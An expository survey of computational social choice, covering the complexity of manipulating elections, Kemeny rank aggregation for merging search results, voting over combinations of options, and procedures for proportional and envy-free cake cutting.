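
The veto rule shows how weighted votes can produce a hard problem. Each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against them wins. Suppose a company's shareholders are choosing among *p*, *a* and *b*, and a shareholder with 50,000 shares has voted against *p*. Six others, who want *p* to win or tie, hold 27, 21, 18, 14, 11 and 9 thousand shares, 100,000 in all. They need at least 50,000 votes against each of *a* and *b*, so they must divide their holdings exactly in half. This is possible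 here because 27 + 14 + 9 and 21 + 18 + 11 both equal 50. But deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two halves with equal sums is an NP-complete problem called partition, and any such list can be turned into an election like this one.

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang worked out, for nearly a dozen voting rules, how many candidates it takes for manipulation by a coalition of weighted voters to become NP-complete. For most rules the answer is three or four. Manipulating a knockout tournament with a randomly drawn schedule is easy with up to six candidates and NP-complete with seven. In 2007, Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra showed that, for every scoring rule, this problem is NP-complete if the rule gives different points for at least two of the places below first, and easy otherwise. Plurality is easy because every place below first earns nothing, so the coalition only has to rank its candidate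 first.

Coalitions of equal voters took longer to analyse. Under maximin, manipulation is easy for one voter but NP-complete for two who must coordinate. The same is true under Copeland's rule if a tie is worth anything other than half a point. In 2010, Faliszewski and Procaccia still listed the complexity of coalition manipulation under Borda's rule as an open problem. Two groups proved it NP-complete the following year, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022).

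Some researchers tried to build resistance into the voting rules. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2003 that adding a preliminary round can make manipulation hard even for a single voter. *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) describes similar work on control by the chair. Copeland's rule resists all eleven standard ways of making a chosen candidate win. Another rule, which the Hemaspaandras built with Jörg Rothe, also resists the eleven matching ways of making a candidate lose, but it combines several other rules awkwardly and lacks the transparency that voters expect. Faliszewski and the Hemaspaandras were still hopeful, and wrote that complexity "may truly be the key to defending elections from manipulation".

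### Worst cases and typical cases

The hardness proofs concern worst cases, and ordinary elections may not be among them. Partition is usually easy to solve. The six shareholders could go through their holdings one at a time, listing every total that some combination of them adds up to. With 100 shareholders who own at most 1,000 shares each, no total exceeds 100,000, so the list stays short and a computer finishes almost at once. Partition is hard only when the numbers are enormous compared with how many there are, and shareholdings are not that large.

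Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein tried in 2007 to show that manipulation is easy in typical elections too. They needed a definition of "typical" that did not depend on one assumption about how people vote. They defined a family of probability distributions over elections, which they called juntas, and argued that an algorithm that usually succeeds on a junta should usually succeed on other plausible distributions. They proved that a greedy algorithm for manipulation by coalitions often succeeds under scoring rules on one particular junta. But their argument for extending this result to other distributions was informal, and other researchers later questioned how useful the notion of a junta was.

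In 2009 Michael Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein found out exactly how far the greedy method can go wrong under Borda's rule. The manipulators write their ballots one after another. Each puts the coalition's candidate first and ranks the others in reverse order of their current scores, so that the strongest rival comes last. Suppose four voters have submitted *a*, *b*, *c*, *p*, then *b*, *c*, *a*, *p*, then *c*, *a*, *b*, *p*, and finally *p*, *c*, *b*, *a*, and a coalition wants *p* to win or tie:

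| Ballots counted | *p* | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four voters | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| First manipulator: *p*, *a*, *b*, *c* | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second manipulator: *p*, *a*, *b*, *c* | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Third manipulator: *p*, *c*, *b*, *a* | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Two greedy manipulators fail because *a* finishes one point ahead of *p*. They could have succeeded with the ballots *p*, *a*, *c*, *b* and *p*, *b*, *a*, *c*, which leave all four candidates on 9 points. With a third member, the greedy method works. Zuckerman and his co-authors proved that one extra manipulator is always enough, so the method can be wrong only when the coalition is exactly the smallest size that could succeed, which should seldom happen.

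Procaccia and Rosenschein also argued that manipulating most elections takes hardly any calculation. If 10,000 people vote more or less at random, the gap between two candidates' totals is typically on the order of 100, the square root of the number of voters. Ten manipulators can almost never close such a gap, but a thousand almost always can by putting their candidate first and sharing the last places equally among the rivals. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved this for scoring rules under fairly general assumptions about the votes, and in 2008 Lirong Xia and Conitzer extended it to a much larger class that includes Copeland's rule and the single transferable vote, though not Dodgson's rule.

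These theorems leave out coalitions whose size is close to the square root of the number of voters. In 2009, Toby Walsh studied such coalitions experimentally under the veto rule. As the coalition grew, its chance of success rose smoothly from almost zero to almost one. The theorems also imply that computational hardness is nearly irrelevant for a single voter in a large electorate, since one ballot almost never changes the result.

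In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm, who had proved many of the hardness results, argued that no sensible rule is usually hard to manipulate. They observed that a coalition of voters can often elect either of two candidates but no others. Under a mild condition on the rule, such a coalition can do no better than to put the one it prefers at the top of its ballots and the other at the bottom. In their simulations there were usually just two such candidates, but they tested only small numbers of candidates and a few ways of generating votes.

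In 2008, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied elections with three candidates, a rule that treats the candidates alike, and voters who each pick a ranking uniformly at random, an assumption called impartial culture. They proved that a voter who replaces their ranking with another random one gets a better result with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is very close to a dictatorship. With three candidates there are only six possible ballots, so a voter could have tried them all anyway, but the theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate are fairly common. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended it in 2010 to any number of candidates. When there are many candidates, guessing takes far less work than trying every ballot.

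Faliszewski and Procaccia concluded that this last theorem rules out the defence for anyone who accepts impartial culture. That may slightly overstate the result, since the theorem concerns an average over all elections, and a rule could satisfy it even if finding a manipulation were hard in many of the manipulable elections. They themselves stressed another weakness, that real voters do not choose rankings at random. Overall, they thought that researchers understood the worst cases well and that all the work on typical cases suggested no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate, but that the matter was still undecided.

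### Voters on a left–right line

One way to make the model more realistic is to assume that voters' preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the shareholders are choosing between a small, a medium and a large dividend. A shareholder with single-peaked preferences never likes the medium dividend least, so nobody votes against it. If *p* is the medium dividend, it wins without the coalition's help. If *p* is one of the extremes, a single vote against it makes it lose, because the coalition's ballots must also be single-peaked and so cannot count against the medium dividend. The coalition does not have to divide its holdings in half in either case, so the hard problem disappears.

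This analysis requires the manipulators' own ballots to be single-peaked, as researchers usually assume, although a dishonest voter might have no reason to comply. Walsh was the first to study manipulation under such preferences, in 2007. Two years later Faliszewski, the Hemaspaandras and Rothe began a systematic study in a paper called *The Shield That Never Was*. The title fits some rules better than others, as these results from the survey by Elkind and colleagues show:

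| Problem | Any preferences | Single-peaked preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted coalition, veto | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Weighted coalition, Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Weighted coalition, single transferable vote | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Coalition of equal voters, Borda | NP-complete | polynomial time for one or two manipulators; open for more |
| Chair deletes voters, veto | NP-complete | polynomial time |
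| Chair deletes voters, Borda | NP-complete | NP-hard |

The problem can become hard again when some voters depart from single-peaked preferences. Let *p* be the medium dividend, and let the shareholder who votes against it be a maverick who prefers both extremes. The six others can vote against the small dividend or the large one, and to succeed they must again divide their holdings exactly in half. Faliszewski and his co-authors proved in 2014 that, for weighted coalitions under the veto rule with *m* candidates, the problem takes polynomial time if removing at most *m* − 3 voters makes the profile single-peaked, and becomes NP-complete if more mavericks are allowed. With three candidates, one maverick is enough. Hardly any real electorate fits a left–right line perfectly, so the easy cases may be less relevant than they look, but the hardness that returns is again only worst-case hardness.

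### What makes a problem hard

As the dispute went on, researchers became less interested in whether a problem is NP-hard and more interested in what makes it NP-hard. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016), which sorts scoring rules into easy and hard cases, recommends "going beyond NP-completeness" through experiments, approximate solutions and the study of fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the part of the running time that can grow very fast depends only on one feature of the input, such as the number of candidates, and the rest grows as a fixed power of the input's size.

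Kemeny's rule can be computed quickly when there are few candidates. *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2014) cites a method that takes on the order of 2*ᵐ*·*m*²·*n* steps for *m* candidates and *n* voters. With twenty candidates and thirteen voters, that is about five billion steps, which take a few seconds, while checking every ranking would take decades. Limiting the number of voters does not help in the same way. Researchers had known since 2001 that the rule is NP-hard with only four voters, but the case of three remained open until July 2026, when *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proved that it is hard too, using a reduction that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found.

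The same kind of analysis spread to bribery, in which an outsider pays voters to change their ballots. If every voter costs the same, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates under typical voting rules. Bredereck and colleagues reported in 2014 that nobody knew whether this also holds when voters charge different prices. Other questions had little to do with attacks. In 2005 Kathrin Konczak and Lang asked which candidates can still win when some ballots are incomplete. Manipulation is the special case of this problem in which the manipulators' ballots are blank and all the others are full.

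The same findings that weaken computational difficulty as a defence against manipulation also make it easier to determine who won. Single-peaked preferences, which can make manipulation easier, also make it possible to find the winner in polynomial time under the rules of Dodgson, Kemeny and Young. Simple greedy methods find Dodgson's winner in all but a tiny fraction of random elections, provided that the number of voters exceeds the square of the number of candidates by a wide enough margin. Using the results on single-peaked preferences requires first determining whether a profile is single-peaked and, if so, under which ordering of the candidates. Elkind and colleagues devote a large part of their survey to methods for doing this.

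### The exponential time hypothesis

When Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick called a problem intractable in 1989, they meant that it needs exponential time, which is more than NP-hardness implies. Later researchers who wanted precise bounds often assumed the exponential time hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps for some constant *c* greater than zero. Under a strong version, roughly, no method is essentially faster than trying all 2*ⁿ* combinations of true and false values when clauses can be longer than in 3-SAT.

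*On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023) contains a bound of this kind for a chair who wants to make a candidate win by adding voters from a pool. Trying every subset of a pool of *n* voters takes 2*ⁿ* trials, which is about a billion for 30 voters. If the strong hypothesis holds, no method can replace the 2 with a smaller number. Replacing it with 1.5 would cut the billion to about 190,000. The proof translates a covering problem into elections, and the bound on the covering problem depends on the strong hypothesis.

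OpenAI's algorithm refutes both hypotheses because its exponent is proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which for large enough *n* is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes them, and an internal Claude model found the core of that refutation on 16 October without human input. The bound on adding voters is therefore no longer supported, but it may still be true. As Lance Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, the failure of the hypotheses does not make their consequences false. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2010) is also affected. Its method for computing Kemeny rankings still works, but it no longer provides evidence that the tournament problem behind the method has no much faster algorithm.

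The NP-hardness proofs described above did not use either hypothesis, so they still hold, and P versus NP is still open. The new algorithm also does not help anyone manipulate an election. A manipulator would have to translate the search for a ballot into 3-SAT, whereas a hardness proof translates in the other direction. The obvious translation uses one variable for each pair of candidates. With twenty candidates, that makes 190 variables and 2¹⁹⁰ possible assignments, but there are only about 2⁶¹ possible ballots. A method only slightly faster than trying every assignment would therefore be slower than trying every ballot.

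The algorithm offers no improvement for any election that could take place. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established method for solving satisfiability problems in practice.

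## Why computer scientists took up voting around 2000

Conitzer and Sandholm's work on manipulation, which began in 2002, was one of several ways computer scientists came to voting. Few of them had set out to study elections. Between 1991 and 2005, those who built software agents, merged search results, designed languages for stating preferences or used logic to check programs all ran into problems that social choice theorists had already studied.

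### Software agents that vote

In the 1980s, researchers who studied how separate programs can work together usually had the programs negotiate. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, proposed having the programs vote instead. They saw negotiation mainly as a way to find out each program's preferences, because a computer can work out the best option once those are known. A vote could also reveal the preferences, if the programs could not gain by misreporting them.

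The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules this out for ballots that only rank the options. Ephrati and Rosenschein avoided it by using payments, following a scheme that the economist Edward Clarke published in 1971. Each agent puts a positive or negative value on every option, and the option with the highest total wins. An agent whose values changed the result pays a tax equal to the margin by which the other agents favoured the option that would otherwise have won. One of their examples has these values:

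| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the other agents | 17 | −22 | 5 |
| One agent | −36 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | −19 | −10 | 29 |

Without this agent, option 1 would have beaten option 3 by 12, so the agent pays a tax of 12. It is still better off, because it values option 3 at 60 more than option 1. Lying would not reduce the tax on option 3, which depends only on what the others declared. The agent's own declaration affects only which option wins, so it never gains by lying.

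Ephrati and Rosenschein then worked through a toy problem in which three agents want the same blocks stacked in different ways. The goals take two, three and four moves to reach, and each agent values its goal at that number. If the agents value only arrangements that fully achieve their goals, the agent with the four-move goal gets its arrangement and pays a tax of 3. If they value an arrangement by the number of moves it saves them, they choose one that is one move away from each of the three goals, and nobody pays a tax.

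The tax has to go to someone outside the group. If the three agents shared it, the first could misstate its values so that the other two paid 2 each, and its third of the proceeds would be worth more to it than the result of reporting honestly. Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore suggested splitting the agents into separate voting groups that pay their taxes to outsiders. They had no remedy for collusion, and they left implementation for later.

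Rosenschein's group then applied these ideas to scheduling. Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1994), in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, described three scheduling methods that users cannot manipulate, in which better privacy requires more computation. In *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (1996), Ephrati and Rosenschein explained why the rules mattered so much. Different people build the agents and can design them however they like, so the designer of the shared environment controls only the rules by which the agents interact. Economists who design auctions are in a similar position. The Clarke tax is closer to an auction than to an election, since it assumes that agents can pay.

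### Kemeny's rule from 1959 to 2005

Merging search results is more like an ordinary election, because search engines return ranked lists and do not pay for influence. For this task, computer scientists chose as their standard a rule that the mathematician John Kemeny first defined in 1959, though Brandt and colleagues find it implicit in Condorcet's writings.

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. For each pair of candidates, it counts the voters who put them in the opposite order, and then it adds up the counts. In the thirteen-voter election from the first section, where the majorities run in a circle, the six possible rankings score as follows:

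| Ranking | Disagreements on Peter and Paul | On Paul and James | On James and Peter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, James | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Paul, James, Peter | 8 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Paul, Peter, James | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| James, Peter, Paul | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| Peter, James, Paul | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| James, Paul, Peter | 8 | 9 | 6 | 23 |

The rule ranks Peter first, Paul second and James third. It breaks the circle at its narrowest majority, James's win over Peter.

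In 1978 Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is essentially the only one that treats candidates alike, respects majority contests in Condorcet's sense and is consistent. A rule is consistent if two districts that separately arrive at the same ranking also arrive at it when they pool their ballots. This is compatible with the earlier result that no rule with the basic properties can both be consistent and always elect a Condorcet winner, because that result concerns districts that agree on a winner, while Young and Levenglick required consistency only for districts that agree on a whole ranking.

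Suppose that in one district, four voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and three rank *b*, *c*, *a*. In another, five rank *a*, *c*, *b*, four rank *c*, *b*, *a* and four rank *b*, *a*, *c*. Kemeny's rule puts *a* first in both districts, with the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* in the first and *a*, *c*, *b* in the second. But when the twenty ballots are pooled, *b* beats each rival by 11 to 9, so *b* is the Condorcet winner and Kemeny's rule puts it first.

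In 1988 Young gave the rule a different justification, which assumes that there is a correct ranking and that each voter judges each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability, greater than one half. The ranking most likely to have produced the ballots is then the one with the fewest disagreements with them. If voters are right 60 per cent of the time, each extra disagreement makes a ranking less likely by a factor of 1.5. Peter, Paul, James is therefore 2.25 times as likely to have produced the thirteen ballots as Paul, James, Peter. This argument suits a jury or a panel of experts better than an electorate, for which there may be no correct ranking.

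The first hardness results for Kemeny's rule came from Atlanta and France around 1989. Its exact difficulty remained unknown until 2005, when Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved that deciding whether a candidate wins is complete for parallel access to NP, as it is under Dodgson's rule. By then, people working on the web had been using Kemeny's rule for several years.

### Merging search results

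In February 2001 there were at least 24 general-purpose search engines. None covered the whole web, some sold places in their results, and web page authors had learned to trick them. In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) treated the engines as voters and the pages as candidates, and looked for a combined ranking that was hard for any one dishonest page to distort. Young's justification fits this setting well, because each engine's list can be seen as a flawed attempt at the right order.

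Search also differs from a political election in having a handful of voters and hundreds of candidates, so a method that is fast only when there are few candidates is no help. Dwork and colleagues proved that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with only four voters, which here are four lists. They started from the problem of removing all cycles from a network by deleting as few arrows as possible. They made each point of the network a candidate and added a candidate for the midpoint of each arrow. Two of the lists put each point before the midpoints of its outgoing arrows, and the other two put each point after the midpoints of its incoming arrows. Any other two candidates appear in opposite orders within each pair of lists, so they add the same number of disagreements to every ranking. The best ranking is therefore the one that goes against the fewest arrows.

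To get an answer quickly, Dwork and colleagues replaced the count of disagreements with the footrule, which adds up how many places each candidate moves between two rankings. Between the rankings Peter, Paul, James and James, Peter, Paul, the candidates move one, one and two places, so the footrule distance is four, while the rankings disagree on two pairs. The footrule distance is always between one and two times the number of disagreements. It is much easier to minimise, because how far a candidate moves does not depend on where the others go. Choosing the places is like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, a problem that can be solved quickly.

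On the thirteen ballots, the footrule gives Paul, Peter, James, which has 19 disagreements instead of the minimum of 16. Dwork and colleagues improved such rankings with a second step, called local Kemenization. It adds the candidates one by one at the bottom of a new list, and each moves up as long as a majority prefers it to the candidate immediately above. Paul goes in first, Peter moves past him by 8 to 5, and James stays at the bottom. This produces Kemeny's ranking here, but in general it guarantees only that swapping two neighbours cannot reduce the disagreements further.

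The weaker guarantee still helps against spam. If majorities of the engines rank every page in one group above every page in another, the corrected list ranks the whole first group above the second. Dwork and colleagues assumed that most engines rank any two pages as most human judges would, so a page that has fooled fewer than half of the engines ends up below the good pages. They conceded that no method of combining lists can help when a page has fooled most of the engines.

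"Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web" (2001) tested ways of merging search results on 38 queries, using the top hundred results from seven engines. Each merged ranking was scored from 0, if it agreed with the engines' lists on every pair of pages, to 1, if it reversed them. Borda's method scored 0.221, and a version of the footrule adapted to incomplete lists scored 0.112. The best method, at 0.105, used a random walk that repeatedly picks a page at random and moves there if most of the lists that rank both pages prefer it to the current one. The method then ranks the pages by how often the walk visits them. Local Kemenization improved the results by about 1 to 3 per cent.

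These figures measure agreement with the engines and do not show whether searchers found the results more useful. About two-thirds of the pages appeared in only one engine's top hundred, so many of the "majorities" consisted of one or two lists. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence on spam was anecdotal. In one example, a page that three engines had ranked 4th, 41st and 43rd fell to 63rd under the random walk and to 144th under the footrule.

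### Voting on combinations of options

Researchers in artificial intelligence who worked on knowledge representation, the study of how to state information so that a computer can reason with it, came to voting because some decisions have too many options to list. *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote* (Lang 2003), a longer version of a 2002 conference paper, describes a group that has to agree on a first course, a main course, a dessert and a wine. With six choices for each, there are 1,296 possible menus. The group could hold four separate votes if the choices were independent, but one voter may want risotto first unless the main course is a vegetable curry, and another may want white wine only with fish.

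Voting separately on choices that depend on one another can produce a result that few voters want. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, in *A Short Introduction to Computational Social Choice* (2007), give the example of 100 voters deciding whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Forty-nine want only the pool, 49 want only the court and two want both. Each project passes by 51 to 49, so the town builds both, the first choice of only two voters. It may even be the last choice of the other 98, if they think building both would cost too much.

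Lang proposed that voters state their preferences in a compact language based on logic, and that a computer work out the winner without listing every option. A voter might submit two goals, "a pool" and "a pool or a court", and prefer combinations that meet more of them. Combinations with a pool come first, those with only a court come next, and those with neither come last. These two goals are enough to rank every combination, even if the town is voting on dozens of other projects.

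However, even simple rules become hard to compute. Suppose every voter states one goal and supports all the combinations that meet it, and the group uses plurality. The winner is the combination that meets the goals of the most voters, and finding it is a version of the satisfiability problem. Lang proved that deciding whether some winning combination has a given feature, such as a pool, is complete for parallel access to NP, which makes plurality as hard in this setting as Dodgson's rule.

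Other familiar ideas also fit this setting badly. Under Borda's rule, a menu's points depend on how many menus are ranked below it, which depends on how finely someone has chosen to describe the dishes. Condorcet winners almost never exist, because voters are indifferent between many combinations. Suppose two of four voters want a pool, one wants no pool and one wants a court, and the town must also vote on a car park that none of them mentioned. Building the pool and the court beats every other plan for those two projects, but it ties with the same plan plus a car park. Lang suggested treating such tied combinations as joint winners.

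No language suited every purpose. Numerical weights are flexible, but people find them hard to supply. Statements such as "other things being equal, I prefer white wine" come naturally, but they leave many pairs of options uncompared, and comparing two options may require an extremely long chain of statements. In *Vote and Aggregation in Combinatorial Domains with Structured Preferences* (2007), Lang studied groups whose voters all have the same dependencies between their choices. If everyone's preference about wine depends on the main course, but not the reverse, the group can vote on the main course first and on the wine once it knows the result. But plurality and Borda's rule, among others, cannot in general be broken down into a series of votes, even for such groups.

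### Social software

Logicians were interested in the procedures themselves. Computer scientists had long used logic to prove that a program does what its designer intended. In *Social software*, Parikh (2002) proposed constructing and checking social procedures just as systematically.

One of Parikh's examples is a method that the mathematicians Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster devised for dividing a cake among several people with different tastes. One person cuts a piece, and anyone who thinks it is too big may trim it, return the trimmings to the cake and claim the smaller piece. The others may trim it again, until nobody thinks it is too big. The last person to cut takes the piece and leaves, and the rest start again. When two people remain, one cuts and the other chooses.

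The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Approaches to Social Procedures* explains Parikh's argument that this cake-cutting procedure is fair, meaning that each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the cake by their own valuation. Programmers often check a loop by finding a condition that stays true each time it repeats. Here the condition is that the main part of the cake is large enough for everyone who still needs a share. It holds at the start, and trimming preserves it by only adding to the main part. With four people, everyone who remains thinks the departing person took at most a quarter, so they value the rest at three-quarters or more, which is enough for three. The same reasoning applies in the next round.

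The proof shows only that the procedure is fair under the chosen definition. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with a story about two farmers who have three and five flatbreads and share them equally with a traveller. The traveller pays them eight gold coins. One farmer proposes splitting the coins equally, and the other wants five because he brought five flatbreads. A wise man awards the second farmer seven, because each person ate 8/3 flatbreads, so the traveller ate 7/3 from that farmer and 1/3 from the other. Logic can be used to check a procedure against any of these standards, but not to decide which standard to use. The Encyclopedia describes social software as an umbrella for several kinds of research rather than a clearly defined field. Parikh's main contribution to the study of voting was a method of verification.

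### Why the routes met

Brandt and colleagues report that computational work on social choice suddenly became more frequent in the early 2000s, and that by 2005 it appeared regularly at several major artificial intelligence conferences. They attribute this to its growing relevance to artificial intelligence, multi-agent systems and electronic commerce. Relevance cannot be the whole explanation, since Ephrati and Rosenschein had argued for its use among agents in 1991 and hardly any other researchers had taken up voting as a result.

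One change was that several groups now had similar problems. Web search produced thousands of rankings to merge. Online commerce had drawn attention to combinatorial auctions, in which people bid for bundles of goods. A bidder would need more than a million numbers to value every possible bundle from 20 goods, a difficulty much like that of ranking menus. Allocating resources among software agents raised similar problems. Designers of such systems could also change their voting rules freely, whereas a country can seldom change its electoral system.

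The groups also shared results and people. Dwork and colleagues cited the 1989 paper by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, and used Kemeny's rule as their standard because Young and Levenglick had already explained its merits. Lang worked with Conitzer and Sandholm on manipulation in 2003, the year after he published his first paper on combinations of options. Rosenschein later studied manipulation with his student Procaccia. These collaborations took place through artificial intelligence conferences, where researchers on agents, logic and preferences already met.

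### The classification of 2007

By the middle of the decade there was enough of this work to survey. In 2007 Yann Chevaleyre, Ulle Endriss, Jérôme Lang and Nicolas Maudet published a short survey that Brandt and colleagues call the first attempt to classify the field. The survey distinguishes research that applies computer science to collective decisions, as in the study of manipulation, from research that applies social choice theory to computer systems, as in merging search results.

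Chevaleyre and colleagues then classify each piece of work by the type of problem and by the technique or issue that researchers bring to it. They list six techniques, which can be matched with problems as follows:

| Technique or issue | Example | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that are hard to compute | Finding Kemeny's ranking | Preference aggregation |
| Combinations of options | Choosing a menu | Voting |
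| Manipulation | Finding a useful insincere ballot | Voting |
| Distributed allocation and negotiation | Exchanging goods until an allocation is envy-free | Fair division |
| Communication | Finding a winner from incomplete ballots | Voting |
| Logic | Verifying the cake-cutting procedure | Fair division |

The list includes three more problems. The first is coalition formation, the question of who will work together and how they should share the gains. If two musicians earn 10 and 20 alone but 50 as a duet, any split that gives them at least 10 and 20 respectively will keep the duet together. The second is judgement aggregation, which combines opinions about whether connected statements are true, and the related task of merging sets of beliefs. The third is ranking systems, in which the voters are also the candidates. The best-known examples are search engines that count a link from one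 web page to another as a vote.

Communication was a newer concern than running time. Suppose eight of nine voters have submitted ballots on four candidates. Four rank *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*, two rank *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* and two rank *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*. Under plurality, *c* has already won, so the ninth ballot isn't needed. Under Borda's rule, *a* and *c* have 14 points each and the others have 10, so it is enough to ask whether the ninth voter prefers *a* or *c*. Such savings are not always possible. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2005 that, in the worst case, finding a Condorcet winner requires communication proportional to the number of voters times the number of candidates.

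The two ways of classifying overlap, and Chevaleyre and colleagues claimed only that they were independent "to some extent". Distributed allocation, for example, counts as a technique but is hard to separate from the problem of dividing goods. The scheme was most useful for showing gaps in the research. Chevaleyre and colleagues noted that researchers seemed to have neglected the computational side of judgement aggregation, and that few had studied how to divide indivisible goods when people state their preferences in a compact language.

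## How fair division and matching came into the field

The 2007 classification already included fair division. Later, one of the Handbook's four parts covered fair allocation and another covered coalition formation, which includes matching. Its editors, Brandt and colleagues, write that social choice theorists do not always consider these subjects part of their field. They say computational social choice included them for "sociological reasons" related to how its research community had evolved, but do not elaborate.

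Allocation problems can be restated as voting problems, but that link alone would not have joined the two subjects. Aziz, Brandt and colleagues (2019) show how to do the restating in *Computational Social Choice: The First Ten Years and Beyond*. Every possible allocation becomes a candidate, and each person is indifferent between any two that give them the same things. Three people sharing eight objects become three voters with 6,561 candidates. Aziz and colleagues add that most results need a separate analysis for each kind of problem, and that findings about computing time usually do not carry over. Voting is also a poor way to share things out, because however three people divide a cake, two of them can always agree on another division that gives both of them more.

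The careers of the people involved suggest that the field took in the subjects its members already worked on. Mathematicians had studied how to cut cakes, economists how to allocate goods and match people, and computer scientists how programs could share resources, mostly without reading one another's work. In his foreword to Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues' *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016), the economist Hervé Moulin observes that the work on cakes had no noticeable influence on economists who design rules for collective decisions, partly because mathematicians did most of it. The artificial intelligence researchers who took up voting around 2000 worked across these subjects, since they wanted programs to share resources as well as to agree on plans. Four people wrote the 2007 classification, and all of them had helped write a survey of resource allocation among software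 agents the year before. Procaccia, who worked on manipulation, presented a theorem about cake cutting at an artificial intelligence conference in 2009.

### Cutting a cake

A cake stands for anything divisible whose parts people value differently, such as land or broadcasting time. Bronisław Knaster and Hugo Steinhaus stated the problem mathematically in the 1940s, and the trimming procedure that Parikh analysed dates from that period. In 1961 Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier published a simpler procedure for *n* people. Someone moves a knife slowly along the cake. The first person to think that the part behind the knife is worth 1/*n* of the whole calls out, takes that part and leaves. The knife continues, and the last person gets what remains.

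Ann, Ben and Carl have a cake of six slices. Each divides 12 points among the slices, so a third of the total value is 4 points. Each person's points for a slice are spread evenly within it.

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Ann calls out first, at the end of slice 2. Ben would have waited until the end of slice 3 and Carl until the end of slice 4. The knife moves on, and Ben calls at the end of slice 4, because slices 3 and 4 are worth 4 points to him. Carl takes the last two slices, which he values at 8.

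The division is proportional, which means that each person gets at least a third by their own valuation. Following the procedure honestly guarantees this share, because a person who calls at exactly 4 points either gets that part or sees it go to someone else when they value it at less than 4 points. But Ben values Carl's part at 6 points and his own at only 4, so he envies Carl.

Computer scientists also study how much work a procedure takes. They usually count two kinds of question, which ask how much a given stretch of cake is worth to someone, and where to cut so that a piece is worth a given amount to them. In the moving-knife procedure, everyone still in the game can mark the point where they would call out, and whoever made the leftmost mark gets the piece up to it. With 1,024 people this takes 524,799 marks. In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a procedure that needs far fewer.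 Everyone marks the point that they think halves the cake, and the cut goes at the median mark. The half of the group with marks to the left shares the left part and the others share the right, so everyone shares a part that they consider worth at least half. Repeating this ten times gives each of the 1,024 people a proportional share after 10,240 marks. Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs proved in 2006 that no procedure can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

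### Envy-free cakes

An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. George Gamow and Marvin Stern asked in 1958 whether any number of people can always divide a cake this way. For three people, John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a procedure in the 1960s. On the same cake it runs as follows:

1. Ann cuts the cake into three parts that she values equally, which are slices 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6.
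2. Ben values these at 2, 4 and 6. He trims the best one until it only ties with the second best, here by cutting off two-thirds of slice 6.
3. Carl chooses first and takes the trimmed part. Ben chooses next (he would have had to take the trimmed part if Carl had left it) and takes slices 3–4. Ann gets slices 1–2.
4. Ben cuts the trimmings into three pieces that he values equally. Carl chooses one, then Ann, and Ben gets the last.

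Carl envies nobody because he chooses first both times. Ben envies nobody because he made two parts tie for best and cut the trimmings equally. Ann chooses her trimmings before Ben but after Carl. She doesn't envy Carl, because even if he got all the trimmings, he would only have slices 5–6, which she values the same as her own part.

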